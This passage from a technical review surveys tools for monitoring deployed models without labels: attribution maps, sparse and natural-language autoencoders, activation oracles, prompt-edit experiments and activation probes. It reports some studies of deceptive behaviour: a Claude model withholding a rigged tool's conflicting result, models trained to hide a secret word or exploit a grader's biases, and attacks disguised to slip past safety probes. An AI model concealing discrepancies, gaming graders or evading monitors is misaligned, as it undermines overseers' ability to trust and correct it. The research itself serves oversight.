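| Knee arthritis, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds, input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The methods highlight the tag in models that rely on it, but also in models that ignore it. On the dog photos, the methods' outputs for the two kinds of model are nearly indistinguishable, so an analyst who knew exactly where to look would probably have flagged both. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the analyst knew about it.

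If the artefact is unknown, the analyst may have only ordinary images to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that the two kinds of model produced on such images and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the artefact. Their measurements don't clearly support this conclusion. For all methods except guided backpropagation, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak by their own rule, so the maps did differ. Interpreting that difference requires knowing how much the maps of two normal models differ from each other.

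Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes with few false alarms, but only when the analyst tested for them. Scores for the medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not differ significantly between a normal model and one that relied on an artefact. Training-point ranking also worked only when the analyst knew which artefact to look for and chose an image that contained it.

A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, gave similar results. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had been told about possible artefacts, and the others had not. With no explanation, the median rating for a model that relied on an artefact was 4 in both groups. SmoothGrad and training-point ranking lowered it to 3 in both groups. Only participants who saw concept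 scores and had been told about possible artefacts clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these similarity scores are very hard to interpret. They constructed ideal heatmaps, which highlight the artefact exactly when they should, and random heatmaps, which contain only noise. On the test for unknown artefacts, where a high score is bad, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the random ones 0.996. The other two scores barely separated them either, so poor results on these measures are weak evidence that explanations fail.

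They replace the human judge with a classifier. For each artefact, they train 100 models that rely on it and 100 that don't. They train the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then test whether it can identify which of the remaining 60 models rely on the artefact, given their explanations. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means the explanations contain no usable information. The ideal heatmaps scored 0.823 and the random ones 0.512.

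They then applied the method to real explanations of models trained on simple computer-generated shapes. The explanations often contained substantial information about whether a model relied on an artefact, but frequently in a form that people couldn't see. This is a fair correction to the claim that explanations are uninformative, but it is much less helpful to an operator. The classifier learned from 140 models whose status was known, each trained with or without the artefact. The artefact is unknown only in that nobody points it out in the image. An operator who doesn't suspect the hospital tag has no such collection of models.

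Tan and colleagues tested false alarms in a different way, by adding a new feature to the test data only, such as a bright pixel in the corner of every image from one class. The model had no chance to learn from this pixel during training, and its predictions didn't change, but several attribution methods gave the pixel more weight. Some of that shift may be accurate, because a network can respond slightly to a pixel it never learned to use. The result is still a warning for deployment, where new features that correlate with the model's answers will appear all the time. Their proposed correction, which reduces attributions that change a lot when the input changes slightly, lowered their measure of the problem by only 1.8% on average.

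### Tracking attributions over time

An operator can avoid judging individual maps by watching for changes in them. *Explanation Shift* (2023) proposes comparing explanations of a model's predictions on its training data with explanations of its predictions on new data. For example, software might average each feature's attributions every month and raise an alarm when the averages move too far from those of a reference period. According to *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024), Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI both offer attribution monitoring of this general kind.

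A simple loan model shows what such an alarm means. Its risk score is 0.5 × debt, with debt in thousands of dollars, and it does not use the applicant's age. The attribution of debt is 0.5 × (debt − 4), where 4 is last year's average debt.

- If applicants get older but their debts stay the same, a monitor of the inputs raises an alarm. The attributions don't change, which is correct because the model doesn't use age.
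- If average debt rises to 6, the average attribution of debt rises from 0 to 1 and the attribution monitor raises an alarm. But if the extra debt leads to as many extra defaults as the model predicts, the model is as accurate as before.
- If debt stops predicting default, perhaps because of a new government guarantee, the model becomes much less accurate. There is no alarm, because this is concept drift with unchanged inputs.

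When average debt rises, the operator could also notice the change from the average risk score, because these attributions sum to the difference between the score and its reference value. Attributions add the most information when the average score stays level but the inputs' contributions to it change. For example, in a model that also uses income, debt might now raise the average score by 1 while income lowers it by 1.

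An alarm means that the model's answers now come from a different mix of features. Whether this is a problem depends on why the mix changed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a doctoral thesis, treats how a shift affects a model's behaviour and how it affects performance as separate research questions. *Explanatory Model Monitoring* cites evidence from synthetic tabular data that tracking attributions can work better than tracking inputs, but notes that it is unclear when tracking attributions reliably reveals a drop in performance. Drift monitoring uses averages, while some anomaly detectors use the attributions of single inputs.

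### Turning activations into features and text

Attribution maps are of limited use for a chatbot because its operators may care more about what the model is planning than about which words it relied on. Three newer tools translate a language model's activations into something readable.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to compress an activation into a short list of active features and then rebuild it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the idea behind it: a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so each number in an activation plays a part in many features. A common version computes the feature strengths z from an activation h and rebuilds an approximation ĥ from them. Training minimises

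‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ,

where the second term penalises having many active features at once. No labels are necessary for this. To name a feature, a person or another language model reads passages on which it is strongly active and writes a description, which can be wrong. A monitor would read a list such as the 15 most active features at each token. Researchers also train probes on these features.

Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. In the version by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and one placeholder for each activation, and the software adds the activations to the oracle's own internal numbers at those positions. The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

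- Questions about an assistant's hidden instructions, whose answers are known because the researchers can read the instructions.
- Yes/no questions from existing labelled datasets, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Predicting the words just before or after a passage from its activations, which needs no labels.

An operator would ask the oracle something like "Is the assistant hiding anything?" and read the answer. In one test, researchers trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

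It is hard to know where such an answer comes from. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle may simply reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case the operator could read the text instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewordings of the question changed their oracles' scores by around 10%.

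The natural-language autoencoder doesn't need a question. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Both first learn from summaries written by another model, and training then rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The idea is that a text that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the information in the activation, but the objective doesn't require the text to be true. The finished versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

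In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The text explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance, and they referred to deception only at the token where it gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model noticing the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's features supported the suggestion that it had worked out the answer in advance. An operator who only searched the explanations for the word "deception" could easily have reached a more alarming conclusion.

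### When the text is wrong

These explanations often contain invented details. One explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, cited a source that the passage never mentioned. The operator can easily check claims about the input against the input itself, but has no such reference for claims about what the model believes or intends, which are the main reason to use the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often right than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens, but they could establish this only for claims about the input.

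It isn't clear whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increase as the explanations become more useful for predicting behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a short final training phase in which a language model judge rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. This made those claims substantially more accurate. It may also have improved claims about the model's thinking, but the reward covers only what the judge can verify.

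Researchers can test some claims about a model's beliefs indirectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether the texts reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. Nobody can observe this suspicion, but researchers can make it more or less likely. The texts mentioned suspicion less often when test prompts were more realistic, and more often when the researchers pushed the activations towards "this is a test". In a sample of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, both about designing tests. This is decent evidence that the readings track something real, but it supports comparisons between groups of transcripts, not a verdict on any single one.

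The compute required by natural-language autoencoders also limits their use in monitoring. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of calls by averaging activations over windows of many tokens. This improved detection of invented facts, which affect a whole passage, until the window became longer than the passage. It worsened detection of a secret word that showed up mainly at one position. An operator would have to choose the window length before knowing which kind of problem to expect.

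### Using prompt edits as ground truth

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) run the most direct test of whether these tools help explain ordinary behaviour. They can't observe the true cause of a behaviour, but they can change the prompt and see whether the behaviour goes away.

In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code. The function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random number by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, treating "max" as the upper limit. After the parameters were renamed to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names were misleading it.

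Their software, called CHIVE, automates such experiments:

1. It samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations.
2. A language model flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new responses each time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge checks how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

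Karvonen, Ong and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by at most 15. They removed cases with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results they couldn't reproduce.

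A strong language model, called the predictor, then reads the original transcript and a description of one edit, and estimates the probability that the edit changes the behaviour. Some predictors can also consult one of the three tools up to five times. The table shows AUROC on 1,294 edits for Gemma-3-27B.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
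| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone for any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model under study, and with more tool calls or token positions. An overnight run in which another model tried to optimise the prompts and settings didn't help either.

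The predictors did use the explanations they read. With those from the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 became more inclined to answer that an edit wouldn't change the behaviour. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did change it and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's texts were about famous streamers, and "xqc" is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. It had given the right answer without the texts.

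The main problem seems to be that the tools report what is present in the activations, but not the causal links. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but both were already in the transcript given to the predictor. They explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Weaker hints of causation were more common, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by just 0.001.

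### How far the negative result extends

The same kinds of tools have done well in tests where researchers trained a model to hide something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, studied a model trained to exploit its grader's known biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Agents equipped with a natural-language autoencoder could identify this motive without seeing the training data. A sparse autoencoder showed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of exploiting the grader.

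Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a planted secret appears in the activations but not in the prompt, which makes it stand out. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, among many other things that are also active. If this is right, these tools are better suited to looking for hidden goals than to explaining why a chatbot gave a particular bad answer.

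A strong model reading the transcript may also need these explanations less. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, to guess writers' native languages from their essays. It did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the essays alone. The descriptions revealed knowledge that the small model had but couldn't report, which is useful if no stronger model is available to read the transcript.

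CHIVE tests mostly fairly simple behaviours, and it covers only causes that someone can isolate by editing the prompt. Anthropic often uses these tools for questions where no such edit exists, such as whether a model knew it was concealing misconduct. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues argue that the tools can still give valuable evidence about internal states, but that causal claims based on them are only suggestive. They also note that most published case studies don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the tool added.

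When a prompt edit can isolate a suspected cause, an operator can make the edit and see whether the behaviour changes. This doesn't necessarily require knowing the correct answer. For example, an operator could test whether a chatbot recommends one brand less often when the prompt no longer mentions a price. Someone still has to decide whether the cause is acceptable. A full CHIVE investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, which is far too much for every request but cheap for a recurring complaint.

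The outcomes of such experiments can also serve as training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to a model and trains it to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour, including how an edit would change it. Most of the labels come from running the assistant and recording what it does. On five tests, including tests for flattery and false claims to have run code, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907. A more capable outside model given only the transcript scored 0.828, and an activation oracle scored 0.796.

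These results suggest a trained observer is more promising than an activation oracle, but its advantage depends on the set-up. When the observer and an outside model could both reason before answering, they performed about equally well. It is also uncertain whether a model has special access to its own workings. Two larger models that learned from the observer's training data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests the observer has such access. But when Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran a similar comparison with two small models, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

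## Probes trained on labelled examples and run on unlabelled traffic

With attribution maps and text explanations, someone still has to decide whether the model did anything wrong. With a supervised probe, people make that decision in advance by labelling its training examples. But the probe's scores may not mean the same thing on live traffic as they did on those examples.

### Fitting the weights

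Developers run each labelled example through the model and save the activation x from one layer. They then adjust the probe's weights w, and a constant b, to reduce the logistic loss

−[ℓ ln p + (1 − ℓ) ln(1 − p)].

Here ℓ is the label, 1 for a bad example and 0 for a good one, and p = σ(w·x + b) is the probe's score. The model itself doesn't change.

The example probe in the first section had weights (1, 0.5, −2) and gave the activation (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 0.62. If the label is "harmful", the loss is −ln 0.62 ≈ 0.47. If it is "harmless", the loss is −ln 0.38 ≈ 0.97. The gradient with respect to the weights is (p − ℓ)x, where p is the score, ℓ is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and x is the activation. One training step of size 0.1 raises the score to 0.67 under the first label and lowers it to 0.54 under the second, so a wrong label moves the weights in the wrong direction.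 The formula for p doesn't contain ℓ, so the trained probe can score unlabelled traffic using only x.

The training sets can be small. Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 examples for their Gemini probes, 1,928 of them short attack prompts. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on their second labelled collection.

How many labels a probe needs depends mostly on what it is meant to detect, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026). The experiments used conversations written by other language models, whose instructions (to write a harmful reply, say) supplied the labels. With Google's Gemma-3-27B, probes for high-stakes conversations, where a mistake could do serious harm, stopped improving after 110 to 170 examples, while probes for whether the model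 had followed the user's instruction needed at least 350.

The difference came from how varied the conversations were for each concept. For every concept, probes achieved half their improvement on any one kind of conversation with around ten examples of that kind. Probes trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds. For instruction-following, the AUROC was 0.80, because failures such as ignoring a document and refusing without reason differ in the activations that a probe reads. Developers therefore need examples of each kind of failure.

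It is hard to generate training examples that match traffic nobody has seen yet. Instruction probes reached an average AUROC of only 0.71 with 590 examples when the generating models knew the concept but not what the test conversations would be like. Checkervarty also used some labelled examples from the same sources as the test data to decide when to stop training, so an operator without such examples might do somewhat worse.

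### Running the probe and combining its scores

A probe takes little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations while answering the user. A linear probe adds one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their probes need about a million times less compute than language-model classifiers of similar accuracy. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra compute.

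An operator also must decide whether the model should wait for the probe. In Khatri's library, an inline probe can stop the model while it writes, and an asynchronous one only observes. The operator can set a time limit on an inline probe and choose whether the request goes through or stops if the probe fails.

The probe gives every token a score, so developers need a rule for combining them. There are three common types:

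- The mean adds up w·x over all tokens and divides by their number.
- Attention takes a weighted average. A second set of learned weights, q, gives each token the weight e^(q·x), divided by the total for all tokens, so that the probe can concentrate on the relevant ones.
- A maximum over windows averages the scores within each run of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

Suppose ten adjacent harmful tokens score 4 each, all other tokens score −1, and the alarm goes off above 0. Attention gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of an ordinary one.

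| Rule | Prompt of 20 tokens | Prompt of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Attention | 3.8 | −0.16 |
| Maximum over windows of ten | 4 | 4 |

The mean, attention and maximum rules all catch the short prompt. In the long one, 990 harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones under the mean and even under attention, so only the maximum catches it. But the maximum is more likely to raise a false alarm as prompts get longer. If one harmless window in 100,000 scores above the threshold, a prompt of a million tokens will contain about ten such windows and will almost certainly raise a false alarm.

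### The Gemini probes and long prompts

Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their harmless data included ordinary chat and coding requests from Google's services, with personal information removed. It also included legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a well-known data breach. Cybersecurity experts wrote or selected the short attack prompts and labelled them. For the long tests, the researchers placed requests among large amounts of public code to create prompts of up to about a million tokens.

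To choose the threshold, the researchers gave a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the share of attacks missed and 2 to the false positive rate on legitimate security questions. Cutting the false positive rate on ordinary traffic by one percentage point therefore counts as much as catching ten percentage points more of the attacks in one test set. This trade-off reflects how rare attacks are and how much Google cares about not interrupting ordinary users, so labels can't determine whether it is a good one.

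The table shows some of the results. The probes were trained only on short prompts, except where stated, and the last column gives results for the same weights on every test set.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
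| Attention probe, using the maximum over tokens after training | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe (attention within windows, then the maximum) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The mean linear probe missed nearly every long attack. Poor training may be part of the reason, since Kramár and colleagues tuned the training settings for larger probes and report that their linear probes also did worse than ordinary logistic regression on public datasets. But the attention probe, which otherwise did well, missed 88% of them, so dilution in long prompts seems to be the main cause.

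This failure would be very hard to notice without labelled long prompts. A probe that misses 99% of long attacks and flags 0.5% of long ordinary prompts raises few alarms, as does a good probe when attacks are rare. The labelled examples used to train the probe and set its threshold wouldn't have revealed the failure, because they were short prompts.

The selected probe's design largely solves the problem. The probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then takes the highest average. Training on long prompts gave a slightly lower weighted error but cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory.

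### Pairing a probe with a language model

A probe can also pass difficult cases to a slower classifier. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. A prompt below the lower one goes through, a prompt above the upper one counts as an attack, and a language model classifies the rest. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone. The combination could also beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, although the error ranges overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

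Pairing a probe with a language model works partly because the two make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging their scores worked better than the probe alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains that if an alarm only triggers a second check, users don't notice most false alarms, so the first stage can use a low threshold and miss less.

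Like Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have probes in live use. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a probe that screens all of Claude's traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, for about 1% extra compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and human responders.

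The main remaining weakness is deliberate evasion. The selected Gemini probe missed about a quarter of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used in place of the probe, still missed 21% of the disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues don't claim that their methods significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They tested probes only on users' inputs, not on the model's replies.

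### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Harmful requests are usually recognisable from the text, but it is harder to judge whether an answer is correct, which an operator without ground truth would particularly like to know. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, tested how well probes predict correctness on unfamiliar data. Their test suite, ProbeDrift, covers question answering and summarisation. They trained over 2,000 probes, mostly with 1,800 examples each, and increased the difference between training and test data in five steps.

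They score each probe with the prediction-rejection ratio. The evaluator removes answers one at a time, starting with those the probe considers least reliable, and tracks the average correctness of the answers that remain. The ratio is

(A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random),

where A is the area under that curve for the probe's order, a random order or a perfect one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and negative scores are worse than chance.

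Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers, which are removed one at a time. In a perfect order, the wrong answers go first, so the average correctness of the remaining answers is 0.5, then 0.667, then 1 and 1, which averages 0.792. Random removal stays at 0.5 on average. If the probe removes a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one, the sequence is 0.5, 0.667, 0.5 and 1, which averages 0.667. The ratio is (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 0.57.

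The table gives the results for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with a small neural network as the probe on its middle layer. Model confidence is the probability the model assigns to its whole answer. It needs no training labels, so its result is the same in every row. The hybrid combines the probe with model confidence.

| Probe's training data | Short answers: probe | Short: confidence | Short: hybrid | Long answers: probe | Long: confidence | Long: hybrid |
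|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.32 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

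For short answers, the probe beat model confidence only when it was trained on labels from the dataset it was tested on, and then by only 0.06. Otherwise, the operator would have done better to use the model's own probabilities than a probe trained on 1,800 labels. With Gemma-2-9B, confidence scored higher even on the dataset the probe was trained on, 0.64 to 0.58. Training on several datasets from a different task worked better than training on a single dataset from the same task, which fits Checkervarty's finding about variety.

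Neither method is much use for long answers on unfamiliar data, but these results depend on how the researchers measure correctness. The table uses AlignScore, a program that estimates whether an answer is consistent with a reference answer. When a language model graded the same probe's test answers, the ratio for long answers on unfamiliar data was between 0.08 and 0.14. In a smaller comparison, a probe trained on the language model's grades scored −0.08 by AlignScore, even on its home dataset. So the two substitutes for ground truth partly measure different things, and a probe learns to predict whichever one its developers train it on.

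### Why the probe stops working

Activations still carry information about correctness on unfamiliar data. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes trained separately on each dataset could still do well. But the relation between activations and correctness changes. A toy model with two activation numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose right answers to trivia questions have activations around (1, 0) and wrong ones around (−1, 0), so training gives a probe with weights (1, 0). If right and wrong summaries have activations around (0, 1) and (0, −1), that probe scores them all about 0. A probe with weights (0, 1) would separate them, but training it requires labelled summaries.

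A probe can also learn a feature that happens to correlate with correctness in its training data. For instance, a model might answer trivia questions more accurately when they are about famous people. A probe that detects fame would then predict correctness well on trivia but be useless for judging whether a summary of a medical paper is correct.

Some design choices reduce how much a probe's score drops when the task changes. On its home dataset, a probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.54, not far below the middle-layer probe's 0.63. When the probes were trained on several datasets from a different task, the last-layer probe scored −0.14 and the middle-layer probe 0.35. Averaging activations over the whole answer was about as good as using only the last token on familiar data (0.58 and 0.57), but much better after a change of task (0.25 and 0.09). A developer who validates on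 familiar data would see little reason to prefer the better design.

This result is less favourable to probes than that of Ravulapalli and colleagues, whose frozen probes still beat model confidence after any single shift. But their shifts changed details such as the vocabulary within one artificial task, a much smaller change than moving from trivia to summaries.

The hybrid method, which Stacey and colleagues call hybrid back-off, measures how far each new activation lies from the training data and relies more on model confidence as that distance grows. This requires no new labels. It keeps the probe's advantage on familiar data and the robustness of confidence on unfamiliar data. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, it beats confidence by 0.09 on the dataset it was trained on and by 0.04 on other datasets when the training data includes similar ones. On less similar data it only matches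 confidence, so the training labels give no benefit there.

With long answers, the method falls back on a signal that doesn't work and performs worse than the probe alone, even on familiar data. The published version also ranks each answer within the whole test set. To score one request at a time, an operator would have to rank its answer against stored past traffic, which could go out of date.

### Where synthetic training data was enough

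Probes for high-stakes conversations generalise much better. McKenzie and colleagues trained theirs only on conversations written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and tested them on six quite different datasets, including medical notes and people's attempts to provoke harmful replies. The best probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to medium-sized language-model classifiers.

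The results are weaker at low false positive rates. With false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. If 1% of 10,000 conversations are high-stakes, this probe would raise 43 correct alarms and 99 false ones. That error rate is acceptable for choosing which conversations to send to a second classifier, but not for blocking users.

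The probe's errors suggest that it relies partly on individual words. It flagged a harmless question about picking up a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous request. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model. Labelling a small amount of data after deployment can therefore help a lot.

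These tests were also somewhat easier than live traffic, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers removed cases that it found ambiguous. They checked samples by hand and found good agreement with its labels. But if GPT-4o can label a conversation correctly by reading it, an operator could use GPT-4o to monitor the traffic directly. The probe would then mainly make monitoring much cheaper, rather than supply missing ground truth. For deception, the text may not show whether the model is being deceptive, so even the training labels are uncertain.

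Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, used synthetic data for a different reason. It wanted to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, and training on real messages would have meant using the private information it was trying to protect. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by Rakuten and the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how they trained probes on synthetic messages in English and Japanese and tested them on real ones.

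The probes read a separate small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which processes each message alongside the main model. Some probes used its raw activations, and others used features from a sparse autoencoder trained on unlabelled text. The sparse-autoencoder probes generalized best from synthetic to real messages, with an F1 score of 96%. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51% when prompted to find the private information directly. Larger language models with accuracy comparable to the probes' cost 10 to 500 times as much.

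Rakuten deployed these probes, but the general case for sparse autoencoders is weaker. Earlier studies mostly found them no better than raw activations for probing. Goodfire also saw no advantage on English-only data, so the benefit may depend on the Japanese text or on this kind of shift. A small language model fine-tuned on the same synthetic data matched the probes at finding the exact extent of each private detail, and beat them when finding at least half of the detail was enough. Goodfire favors probes because adding one for a new category adds very little overhead, while a fine-tuned model needs more training.

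Probes for the correctness of an answer plausibly transfer less well than probes for high-stakes situations or phone numbers, because correctness depends on the world as well as the text.

### When the operator changes the model

A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one particular model, so a change to the model can break the probe even if the traffic stays the same. Small numerical differences are mostly harmless. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) trained 768 probes and tested them under different batch sizes and numerical precisions. Two to nine times as many individual verdicts changed as the overall accuracy suggested, but the changes went equally in both directions.

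Further training of the model is a bigger problem. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, updated two small models and retested the probes trained on the original versions, without retraining them. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save money, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Privacy probes were affected most, and probes that separate safe from unsafe prompts of similar wording were affected least.

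New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was still there but had moved. Duan repaired the old probes without labels by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. This could help operators who fine-tune a model regularly, but the tests used the same data before and after each update, so realignment has not been shown to help when the traffic changes too.

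Moving a probe to an entirely different model is harder, because the new activations may contain a different number of values with different meanings. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each activation through its relation to a shared set of 300 to 600 unlabelled examples, called anchors. The steps are:

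1. Run the anchors through the old model and save their activations from all layers.
2. For each labelled training example u, compute its angle to every anchor v, arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)), and train the probe on this list of angles.
3. Run the same anchors through the new model. Describe each new input by its angles to them, and apply the old probe unchanged.

A message that is 40° from one anchor and 75° from another in the old model may have similar angles in the new one, even if the new model's activations are twice as long. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance in AUROC. For example, a probe that predicts whether a mathematics solution will be correct scored 81.8% when trained and tested on the same model and 78.0% after transfer. Chance is 50%, so the probe kept 28.0 of its 31.8 points above chance, or 88%.

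The average includes some complete failures. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probe scored 52.4%, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on that model's own labelled solutions scored over 78%, so the information was there in a different form. Bakker and Louizos detected the failure using labels for GPT-OSS. An operator who used the method for lack of labels would have only the probe's scores and could not tell that it had failed.

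Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, instead rotate the old probe to fit the new model. They run 600 unlabelled sentences through both models, subtract each model's average activation, and find the rotation R that minimises

Σ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖²,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' activations for sentence i. The new probe's weights are then Rw. If the old probe points along (1, 0) and the new model represents everything a quarter turn away, for instance, the new probe points along (0, 1).

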